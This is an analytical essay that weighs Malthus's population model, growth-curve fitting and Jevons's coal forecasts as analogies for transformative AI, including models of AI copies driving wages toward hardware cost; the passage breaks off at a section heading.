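# Malthus, resource limits and past catastrophe forecasts as analogies for transformative AI

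## The two arguments and the terms they use

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has had effects on that scale so far, so people who try to forecast them look to history for comparisons, mostly to make one of two arguments. The limits argument is that AI-driven growth will slow, stop or reverse, because populations, resource use and particular technologies have often grown fast for a while and then run into a limit. The track-record argument is that warnings about AI are probably wrong, because forecasters have announced famine, resource exhaustion and the end of civilisation many times and civilisation is still here. Both arguments draw on much the same history, which usually begins with Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798).

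### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives the transition. They could do the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment, or more than half of world wages, for roughly what it costs to employ people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

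Transformative AI is defined by its effects, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which are defined by their abilities. An AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. An AI could be transformative without being either if it were good enough at a few very important tasks, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses.

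Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

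The word "comparable" is still vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They proposed a common core, which is that the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity passes that test, so the test sets a minimum and doesn't measure how large the change is. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, require much more. Under their definition, unaided machines must perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The choice of definition affects the limits argument, because a shortage of chips or electricity could keep AI from doing all of the world's paid work while still leaving it able to do half.

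### The limits argument

Written out, the argument needs three premises.

1. Growth in past populations, resource use and technologies ran into limits, and then slowed, stopped or reversed.
2. AI progress and AI-driven economic growth are growth of the same kind, and they draw on finite inputs.
3. The limit will bind before AI becomes transformative.
4. Conclusion: AI-driven growth will slow, stop or reverse before AI becomes transformative.

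People who use the argument often state the first two premises and leave out the third. A popular slogan is that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves). *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that this is technically true, since no process can grow forever, but objects that the slogan gives no date. Without premise 3, it follows only that growth will end at some point, and AI could still transform the economy before then.

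### Three laws of growth

Premise 3 is hard to support from growth data alone, for a mathematical reason. Let N be the size of whatever is growing, t the time and r a constant growth rate.

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = rN. N adds the same percentage in every period and doubles every 0.69/r units of time, with no end.

Logistic growth follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is a ceiling. The term in brackets is close to 1 when N is small, so growth starts out nearly exponential. The term falls toward zero as N nears K, so growth slows. The result is the S-shaped curve of the slogan, which is steepest at its inflection point, where N is half of K.

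Hyperbolic growth follows N = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T a fixed date. Differentiating gives dN/dt = N²/C, so the percentage growth rate, N/C, is proportional to N. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is 40 years off, N doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and at T the formula reaches infinity. Growiec and Prettner point out that output cannot physically become infinite, though they think a strong acceleration is possible. A hyperbolic forecast must therefore fail before T, but the formula can't be used to predict how large N will be when it does.

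The next comparison is between logistic growth that starts at 1% of its ceiling and exponential growth from the same starting point at the same r.

| Logistic size, as share of K | Growth rate, as share of r | Exponential size at the same moment, as share of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 891% |

The exponential and logistic curves barely separate over the first tenfold increase. With a doubling time of seven months, that increase takes 23.3 months on the exponential and 24.2 on the logistic. The scatter in almost any real measurements would hide a difference of about one month. By the time the gap is clear, growth has already reached a substantial fraction of the ceiling, K. Early data therefore constrain K so weakly that an S-curve fitted to them can give nearly any value for it.

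There was a similar dispute over AI progress in 2026. The research organisation METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete half the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Since the inflection comes at half of K, this fit implied that AI would never handle tasks more than twice as long as the curve gave for that day. The sigmoid had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but Ge et al. warn that the comparison is unfair because METR fitted its curve by a different criterion. They also say that data alone cannot rule out either shape. Their second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language models by another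 for their trained reasoning, gave projections close to METR's until about July 2026. Alexander ranks the paper first in a list of misidentified sigmoids, citing the next model released after the analysis.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the opposite possibility, that progress has sped up. Epoch, a research institute, fitted several curves, including a linear and a hyperbolic one, to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, and Ge and colleagues attribute the recent gains to them too. The main open question is whether another improvement of that size will follow when this one runs out, which can't be answered by choosing a curve.

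Alexander thinks a sceptic should therefore offer either a model of the process, including its data centres, spending and algorithms, or a default for people who have no model. As a default he suggests Lindy's Law, which says that on average a process lasts about as long again as it has lasted already. In his version, the chance that a trend already t years old survives another x years is t/(t + x). If the present era of AI scaling began in 2019, the median forecast is seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. He admits that he doesn't know what this distribution means in the case of AI, and a sceptic could reasonably reject it, but would still need some other basis for saying when the trend will end.

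### Carrying capacity and overshoot

In ecology, the ceiling K is the carrying capacity, the largest population or activity that a given resource base and technology can sustain. Technology matters a great deal for human growth because people, unlike most animals, can raise their ceiling by substitution, which means replacing a scarce input with another material, method or source.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, grant that S-curves predict the carrying capacity of some animal populations well, but think they do worse with things that depend on the course of history. Their example is a forecast by Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to a very wide range of things. Around 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at about 72%, though he called the figure notional. When Fisher and Severini wrote, American adoption was around 92% and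 still rising. Internet adoption was also an easy case, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, while an economy has no such obvious maximum.

Modis's long-standing opponent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, agrees that each technology levels off. But he holds that successors arrive in a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Alexander's account of airspeed records suggests how such a cascade can end. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later engines as each type reached its limit, until the record stood at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type.

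Plain logistic growth never passes K, because the per-capita growth rate falls as soon as the population rises. Overshoot is growth past a sustainable level, followed by decline, and it happens when growth slows too late. A herd, for example, can eat down its pasture before hunger slows its breeding. One way to model the delay is to make the per-capita growth rate depend on the population a time τ earlier, so that dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t − τ)/K). If growth is fast enough or the delay long enough, N climbs past K and then falls.

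### The track-record argument

This argument also needs three premises.

1. Many past warnings of catastrophe were wrong.
2. Among all such warnings, the false ones far outnumber the ones that came true.
3. Warnings about AI belong in the same group, and nothing known about AI sets them apart.
4. Conclusion: warnings about AI are probably wrong.

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey 2023) gives perhaps the plainest version of the argument. It lists four forecasts of disaster made between 1963 and 2002 and concludes that people should treat fears about AI with some skepticism. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* relies on a single comparison, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent forecaster of AI catastrophe, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is more careful. It argues that the number of predicted apocalypses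 and the similar ways they spread point to a common social pattern, but it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. On that view, past predictions justify initial skepticism about AI catastrophe, but the details of the AI case can still overturn it.

Premise 2 usually goes unstated. In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander tries to rebuild the argument in a form that works, and finds that a list of false alarms supports it only if false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored. He describes the work of showing this as "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

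The missing premise is a claim about a base rate, which is the share of past cases that turned out a given way. The set of past cases used for comparison is called the reference class. Insurers use base rates when they price a policy from the records of similar customers. For AI, the difficulty is deciding which past cases count as similar. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero, but calls this only mild comfort. Any recorded rate would have to be zero, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

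The choice of reference class can change the answer a lot. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) considers AI as a risk, as a transformation and as a continuation of the past. When it compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, it predicts long-run growth with shocks along the way. Karnofsky has remarked that there have been two transitions of the relevant size in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. That gives a rate of 2% per century over the whole period, but 33% over the last 300 years. Karnofsky did not derive either rate and concluded only that such a transition is not unprecedented.

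### How the two arguments come apart

People who accept the limits argument doubt that AI will grow as forecast, while those who accept the track-record argument doubt that it will do great harm. Fisher and Severini put the question of whether AI will transform society before the question of whether that would help or hurt, and they complain that public debate tends to skip the first question. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, very powerful AI can lead to abundance if its goals match human flourishing and to extinction if they don't, so a forecast of fast growth doesn't settle whether AI will do harm.

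People hold these views in most combinations. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator interviewed by Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, expects AI to start improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he sees AI as a game with many players in which somebody has to pay for every data centre. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks that doomerism may be counterproductive. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become but still considers the extinction risk exaggerated. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects small economic effects over ten years and warns against "AI hype", as Fisher and Severini report.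 Their references include an article of his on human misuse of AI as a more immediate risk than superintelligence.

The two arguments are not fully independent. Some warnings can come true only if AI becomes transformative, and a sound limits argument would refute those but not warnings about misuse. Many of the failed warnings were also limits arguments, in which the forecaster expected growth to run out of some input and it didn't. Each such case supports the track-record argument and counts against the first premise of the limits argument. Anyone who wants to use both arguments has to explain why the limit didn't constrain growth in those cases but will constrain AI.

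### A test for historical cases

Most old forecasts rest on a chain of steps, and a case is relevant to AI only through the step that decided the outcome. Scoring forecasts as right or wrong is too coarse to identify that step, so we ask five questions about each case.

1. What did the forecaster predict, how much of it, and by when?
2. By what mechanism was it supposed to come about?
3. What happened?
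4. Which link in the mechanism failed, or held?
5. Does AI have that link?

If a predicted shortage never came because buyers switched to a substitute, that is a reason to doubt a forecast that AI developers will run short of some input, provided they have a substitute too. It has little bearing on a warning about something other than a shortage. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people heeded it. The link that failed is then the assumption that nobody would act, and for AI the fifth question becomes whether anyone would act in time.

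## Malthus's population model and AI workers that can be copied

Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798 to argue against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected reason and better institutions to free most people from poverty. His main claim was that population growth would undo any such improvement in labourers' living standards, though he is usually remembered for predicting a famine that never came. Some economists now make a very similar claim about living standards in a world where AI does human work.

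### The argument of 1798

Malthus started from two postulates: people need food, and sexual desire will stay about as strong as it is. He argued that an unchecked population grows exponentially, or "in a geometrical ratio", while food production grows at best in an arithmetical ratio, by the same amount in every period. He took his rate of population growth from the United States, where he understood that the population had doubled in 25 years. For Britain, he supposed that farmers could raise the annual harvest every 25 years by an amount equal to the current harvest, and he thought nobody could reasonably expect more.

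| Years from the start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Since people can't live without food, Malthus expected two checks to keep Britain from reaching 112 million people with food for only 35 million. The preventive check reduces births, as couples who foresee that they couldn't feed a family marry late or not at all. The positive check increases deaths, because the children of the poor get too little food and care, and in the worst cases epidemics and famine follow.

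He also described how the checks work over time. Population grows a little faster than food, so the same harvest has to feed more people. Wages fall, food prices rise and fewer couples marry. Cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more hands and clear new land, until food has caught up and labourers are about as well off as before. Then the population starts growing again. Condorcet had allowed that population might outrun food in some very distant age, and Malthus answered that this had happened long ago. In his account the condition was permanent, and labourers could never live far above subsistence for long.

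That claim failed over the next two centuries because Malthus was wrong about population. People who had plenty of food eventually chose to have fewer children. His allowance for food was not far off, though partly by luck. Malthus also did the calculation for the whole world, starting from a billion people. On his arithmetical ratio, the food supply after 225 years, in 2023, would be enough for 10 billion people at the diet of 1798. The world had about 8 billion people in 2023, and the historian Bret Devereaux writes in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) that farmers can already grow enough for 10.5 billion.

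### The modern version of the model

Economists now express the argument as two relations. The first gives income per person, y:

y = A(X/L)^α

Here A is the level of technology, X is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of people, all of whom work. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly crowding lowers income. In the second relation, L grows when y is above a level y* and shrinks when y is below it. This y* is the income at which births exactly replace deaths. It is usually called "subsistence", but it can be well above the edge of starvation.

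The population stops changing when y equals y*. Call the population at that point L*. Then y* = A(X/L*)^α. Dividing both sides by A and taking the 1/α power gives (y*/A)^(1/α) = X/L*, and therefore

L* = X(A/y*)^(1/α)

L* is the carrying capacity, which in this model rises with technology.

Suppose α is 0.5, so that 1/α is 2. If an invention doubles A, L* quadruples. Income doubles at first, because the population hasn't had time to grow, and then falls back as it does.

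| Population (1 = before the invention) | Income per person (1 = before the invention) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

In the long run, better technology increases the population but leaves each person as poor as before. Only a change in y* can alter long-run income. If couples marry later, so that births match deaths only at a 20% higher income, people end up 20% richer and the population is 31% smaller. Recurring disease has the same effect by raising the death rate. In the model, Malthus's preventive and positive checks are therefore two ways of setting y*.

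### Testing the model on the years before 1500

If the model is right, places with better technology or better soil should have had more people in the distant past, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed a measure of technology that population density had not caused, since a crowded society may invent more. They used the number of years since each region took up farming, because regions that farmed earlier tended to be more advanced later in communications, metalworking, pottery and transport.

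Some unmeasured advantage could still have led to both early farming and dense settlement. Ashraf and Galor therefore reran the analysis using only the variation in farming dates that they could trace to luck, namely how many wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication had lived in each region. In the 96 countries with available data, the estimated effect of 1% more farming history on population density in 1500 rose from 1.39% to 2.08%.

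Income data exist for far fewer places. Among 31 countries in 1500, those with a 1% longer farming history had, on average, 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. Those with 1% more productive land had 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income per person. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the pattern was the same in the years 1 and 1000.

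This is good evidence that better technology mostly increased population rather than income, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on income. The sample has so few countries that an income effect of 0.4% instead of 0.16% would also fit the data. The income figures are reconstructions by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and they would be useless here if he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence. Ashraf and Galor cite his denial that he did this and report that their results hold up in checks designed to address the concern. A comparison across countries also can't show how long a richer society took to become poor again.

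### How weak the feedback was in England

England has records good enough to measure that speed. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses builders' wages and population estimates for each decade from 1250 to 1870. In the simplest version of its model, an employer pays each worker what one more worker would add to output. This is a fraction 1 − α of output per worker, and landowners get the rest. If population changes but technology doesn't, wages and population move along a fixed curve, which shifts when technology improves.

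Bouscasse and colleagues could estimate the curve's slope because the Black Death killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to technology. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the country could not have returned to the same point. They estimate from these movements that α was 0.54 and that productivity growth was zero until 1600, about 2% per decade from then until 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

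So far this looks consistent with Malthus's model, but the population responded surprisingly slowly. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took more than 100 years to make up half of the loss, and two earlier studies put the figure at 107 and 431 years.

In the simple model, when productivity grows by 2% per decade and α is 0.54, the population must grow by 3.7% per decade (0.02 divided by 0.54) just to stop income from rising. Because families respond only weakly to income, the population grows that fast only when income is about 1.5 to 2.4 times y*. Productivity growth of 0.2% a year, too slow for anyone alive to notice, was enough to keep income well above the level to which Malthus thought it must return. Income would have fallen back to that level only if productivity growth had stopped, and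 even then the fall would have taken centuries.

Devereaux makes the same point as a historian. He accepts that Malthus's conclusions follow from his premises, but denies that societies had enough time for their populations to reach the limit. New farming methods, trade, mills and draught animals kept creating what he calls "headroom" for growth, and invasions, plagues or further inventions usually arrived before a society had filled it. He adds that measuring food per person misses some real gains. Once farmers can feed people who aren't needed to work the land, those people can make pottery and tools or build aqueducts, so two societies that both eat 3,000 calories per person a day can live very differently.

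### How people escaped

Three changes ended the pattern, each affecting a different part of the model. Productivity growth sped up, as the English figures show. Land also became less important. Before the steam engine, most energy came from firewood and fodder, which took a lot of land to grow, whereas coal took up very little. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, and they credit this fall with much of the extra growth of the Industrial Revolution. A smaller α means that each additional person lowers everyone's income by less.

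For a while, population growth absorbed most of the gain. English wages stagnated in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, a period historians call "Engels' pause". Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that rapid population growth held wages down. If they are right, the pause was a late Malthusian episode and a poor precedent for machines replacing workers. People who worry about automation today often cite another common explanation, that owners of capital took the benefits of new machinery.

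The third change was the demographic transition, in which death rates fall some decades before birth rates do, and population grows very fast in between. Malthus was writing just as Britain entered it, and in Devereaux's account he mistook a phase that each society passes through once for the normal state of mankind. By UN estimates, women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in the early 2020s. *From Stagnation to Growth* (Galor, 2004) surveys theories that try to explain both the long stagnation and the later growth with a single model. A common idea is that faster technical change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

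In the model, the transition breaks the second relation. Above some level of income, getting richer lowers population growth, so nothing pulls income back to y*. Malthus's forecast failed at this link. Better farming, including the Green Revolution crops of the 1960s, helped for a time, but on its own it would only have raised L*.

### Workers that can be copied

The owner of an AI system that can do a person's job can copy the software at almost no cost and run as many copies as the available hardware allows, so the number of such workers doesn't depend on how many children people want. The economist Robin Hanson modeled what this could do to wages in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers at first do only the jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more productive and raises wages. As computers take over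 most jobs, their replacement of human workers can outweigh this effect, and human wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies Malthus's population model to "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. Employers copy the best workers until an em's wage barely covers the cost of the hardware it runs on. The em economy perhaps doubles every month, but nearly all ems live at subsistence, like Malthus's labourers.

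Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work. He argues that deploying it would hugely increase the labour supply, L. If some essential input can't grow at the same pace, each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and wages fall. In Malthus's model, wages stop falling at human subsistence, because below it people die and labour becomes scarce again. With AGI, they can fall to the cost of running one more AGI, which could be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

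An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the figures chosen. Suppose an AI can do a job as well as a person who earns $30 an hour, on hardware that costs $2 an hour to buy, house and power. A firm that runs a copy gets $30 of work for $2, so firms keep adding copies. If α is again 0.5, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so it reaches $2 when the total, human and AI together, is 225 times the original number. An invention that doubles productivity then raises the wage to $4, but firms add copies until it returns to $2. As in Malthus's 1798 model, the lasting effect is a larger number of workers, now 900 times the original.

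A person earning $2 an hour for 2,000 hours a year makes $4,000. That would be a disaster for most workers in rich countries, but it is still above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. One person working those hours would fall below the line only if the hardware cost less than about 55 cents an hour. For the wage to fall literally below subsistence, hardware has to get cheaper or food has to get more expensive. Barnett argues that an AGI that doesn't tire or forget things as people do would get more done per unit of energy, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, and that a very large population of AGIs would compete with farms for land, which would raise the price of food.

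The fall would also take time, because firms can't run copies on hardware that nobody has built. Suppose that 100 million people do this kind of work and that the initial hardware can run a million copies. Reaching 225 times the original workforce then takes about 14.5 doublings. Growiec and Prettner expect output growth with fully automated labour to approach the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20 to 30% a year based on the historical record. At that pace the doublings take between 38 and 55 years. If hardware doubled every year, they would take less than 15. Until then hardware is scarce, and its owners can charge what a copy earns, which is far more than it costs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, accounts for this scarcity. In his model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, meaning what that computing power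 could have earned elsewhere.

### Work that AI can't do

One reply is that some work will remain for people, but whether this keeps wages up depends on the kind of work. Suppose every building needs an hour of inspection by a person for each hundred hours of work that a machine can do. As machines multiply, inspectors become the scarce input, and their pay rises with the amount of building. Partial automation can raise wages in this way, and something similar happens in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have. The scenario is built on assumptions and is not evidence of what will happen, but it illustrates Hanson's first stage.

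Restrepo examines what happens later, distinguishing bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, without which the economy can keep growing. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. Output eventually rises in proportion to computing power, so if the number of people stays constant, their wages become an ever smaller share of output. But Restrepo assumes from the start that computing power can do all economically valuable work. The building inspectors in the example keep their pay if the law requires a human or customers insist on one. Barnett accepts that regulation and a preference for human workers could keep wages high, which is partly why his odds aren't higher.

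A more general version of the reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett objects that the principle guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up ten reports for each meal and the person gives up only one, so the person should cook. But if hardware costs $2 an hour and anyone can get more of it, an AI can cook ten meals for $2, and nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents a meal. If hardware is so scarce that it rents for $200 an hour, the cap rises to $20. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and the cap is higher in the second only because hardware is scarcer.

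Working horses went through something like this. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in England peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam had taken over long-distance transport. Railways brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them from there. Motor vehicles then took over the short-distance work too, and by 1924 fewer than 2 million working horses remained. Clark writes that all of the horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

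The case of horses shows that a worker can benefit from mechanisation for decades and then be almost entirely replaced by the next machine. But horses mainly supplied muscle power, and the engine replaced nearly all of it. A technology that replaces people to the same extent has to meet Barnett's definition of AGI, so we can't use the comparison with horses to predict whether AI will get that far.

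### Tools, factories and land

Another reply is that AGIs could also build factories and carry out research, so the capital and technology that make workers productive would grow along with the number of workers. If every input doubles, including land, output doubles and wages stay the same. Barnett takes this reply seriously, and thinks innovation could well keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI arrives, as it did after the Industrial Revolution.

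His argument therefore needs an input that can't grow, and the result is extremely sensitive to that input's share of income, α. The worked example set α at 0.5, as if half of all income went to owners of fixed resources such as land. The next table shows how many times larger the total workforce must grow for the wage to fall from $30 to $2 at other values of α, assuming investors supply tools and factories in step with the copies.

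| α | Kind of economy | Growth in the number of workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | England before the Industrial Revolution | 150 times |
| 0.29 | England in 1860 | 11,000 times |
| 0.05 | Hypothetical economy in which land matters little | 3 × 10^23 times |

An α of 0.05 seems closer to a modern economy than the other two values. At that value, crowding on the land would never lower wages that far in practice, so the Malthusian forecast would need some other mechanism.

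Investors might not add tools as fast as they add AI workers. While a copy earns $30 and costs $2, they would rather buy more copies, leaving each worker, human or AI, with less equipment. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. I would expect this to depress wages for a time, but scarce tools earn high returns, which draw investment back to them.

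Land could also become more important again. The model assumes that α is constant, but if AGIs can't easily do without land or energy, the owners of land and energy will take a growing share of income as these resources become scarce. Barnett expects this in the long run because he thinks productivity growth has to end. At 1% a year for 30,000 years, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing argument that productivity can't grow forever, but it doesn't show that growth will end before 2125, and Barnett himself believes we are still far from the physical limits. His 2 in 3 odds for the century must therefore rest mostly on his judgment about how fast the number of copies will outgrow everything else.

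### Who owns the hardware and the land

Low wages need not make people poor. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by the AI company Mechanize, predicts that full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because they also have income from investments and other sources.

The worked example with α at 0.5 allows both outcomes. Before the AI arrives, each hour of work produces $60, of which $30 goes to the worker and $30 to landowners. Once the workforce is 225 times as large, output is $900 for each hour that people used to work. Half of this pays for labour at $2 an hour, and nearly all of that $450 covers the running costs of the copies. The other $450 goes to landowners. A worker who owns an equal share of the land therefore goes from $60 to $452, while one who owns no land goes from $30 to $2.

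The result for the second person depends on politics, so the comparison with horses doesn't hold here. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. People can tax the owners of land and hardware and share out the proceeds. Malthus himself opposed poor relief because he thought it encouraged the poor to marry and have children without adding to the supply of food. That objection doesn't apply here, because a payment to a person doesn't cause any firm to run another copy, and richer people have not generally had larger families since the demographic transition.

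It is less clear that people would keep the power to vote themselves such payments. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores the possibility that human-level AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk and thinks a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom is also possible. Barnett and colleagues are right that wages are only one source of income, but if votes stopped counting, people who own little capital would depend on the goodwill or self-restraint of those who own it.

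### Where the model fits software better than people

Malthus's central assumption was that population grows whenever a worker earns more than it costs to keep one. This was weakly true of people before 1800 but then stopped being true, because parents want things other than as many children as they can afford. A firm that rents out AI workers has no similar reason to stop adding copies while each new one brings in more than it costs. Because the economics of software has no equivalent of the demographic transition, Malthus's failure is poor evidence against Barnett's forecast.

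AI workers also fit Malthus's model better because their numbers can grow faster. English families took more than a century to make up half the loss from a plague, which left plenty of time for new inventions. Hardware that doubles every few years leaves much less. Growiec and Prettner add that human cognitive power is tied to brains, which nobody can copy, whereas computing power per person can keep growing. Slow productivity growth kept English wages above subsistence, but it would not keep wages above the running cost of copies that multiply at 25% a year.

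The subsistence wage, y*, also behaves differently for AI workers. A person needs about as much food as in 1798, while better chips make an AI worker cheaper to run. Progress therefore lowers y* as well as raising A. If α is 0.5, doubling A and halving y* raises the number of workers that the economy can sustain 16-fold and halves the wage, whereas the wage of Malthus's labourers would return to its old level.

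Of the model's assumptions, fixed land currently fits AI workers worst. It suited an economy that got its food, fuel and clothing from fields. Copied software needs electricity, chips and buildings, which investors can keep adding for a long time, though perhaps not as fast as they would like. The Malthusian model therefore gives little support to the limits argument. Even with α at 0.5, output in the worked example grows 15-fold before the wage reaches its floor, which would count as transformative.

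The assumption of competition is also doubtful. No one decides how many children a country has, but a few companies own the leading AI models and could profit by running fewer copies at a higher price. Growiec and Prettner think that one AI may eventually dominate the others, in which case competition would no longer push the price down to the cost of hardware. Governments could also limit the number of copies, since data centres are easier to count than births. In the example, a tax of $10 on each hour of AI work would stop the wage from falling below $12. The workforce would then grow about 6-fold instead of 225-fold, and output 2.5-fold instead of 15-fold. Such a tax would work like Malthus's preventive check, except that a legislature would make the decision instead of individual couples.

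## Forecasts that coal and oil would run out

Coal helped Britain escape the limit Malthus described, but coal is also finite. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons applied Malthus's argument to coal in *The Coal Question*. Britain had repealed its tariffs on foreign grain in 1846 and was paying for imports with goods from coal-fired factories, so Jevons thought the country depended on coal as it had once depended on grain. He also argued that more efficient engines would make Britain burn more coal. Many people now make a similar argument about AI and computer chips.

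### What Jevons calculated

Reliable national figures for coal output began only in 1854. Output grew by an average of 3.26% a year over the next nine years, but it rose and fell with trade. Jevons therefore measured growth between two boom years, 1854 and 1861, which gave 3.7% a year, and settled on 3.5%. At that rate, the 83.6 million tons of 1861 would become 2,607.5 million by 1961, and Britain would use about 100 billion tons in 110 years. The best estimate put the country's coal at 83 billion tons down to 4,000 feet, and the deepest mine reached only about 2,500 feet.

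Actual output grew by about 2.4% a year until 1913, when it peaked at 292 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). At 3.5% growth, it would have reached about 500 million that year. Output in 1961 was at most 11% of the extrapolated figure, since no year has exceeded the 1913 peak. By 2025, output had fallen to 120,000 tonnes, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026). Growth of 3.5% would have required about 24 billion tons in that year alone, nearly as much as the 25 billion tonnes Britain has dug up and burned since 1850, according to Electric Insights' *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power* (2024).

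Jevons offered the 1961 figure as a hypothesis, not a prediction, to show that growth at that rate could not last. He forecast that the check to growth would become noticeable within a century, and that fuel might become expensive enough within a lifetime for Britain to lose its industrial lead. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because rising costs would stop the digging long before the coal was gone. Two royal commissions, appointed in 1866 and 1901, still treated his table as a prediction and dismissed his argument when output fell short. Palladium describes the "coal question" as the idea that industrial civilisation would end when the coal did, and adds that it made almost no impression on the public. That idea goes well beyond what Jevons claimed. A list of failed catastrophe warnings could include this popular version, but the book itself is a poor example.

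### Why Britain left coal without the decline he feared

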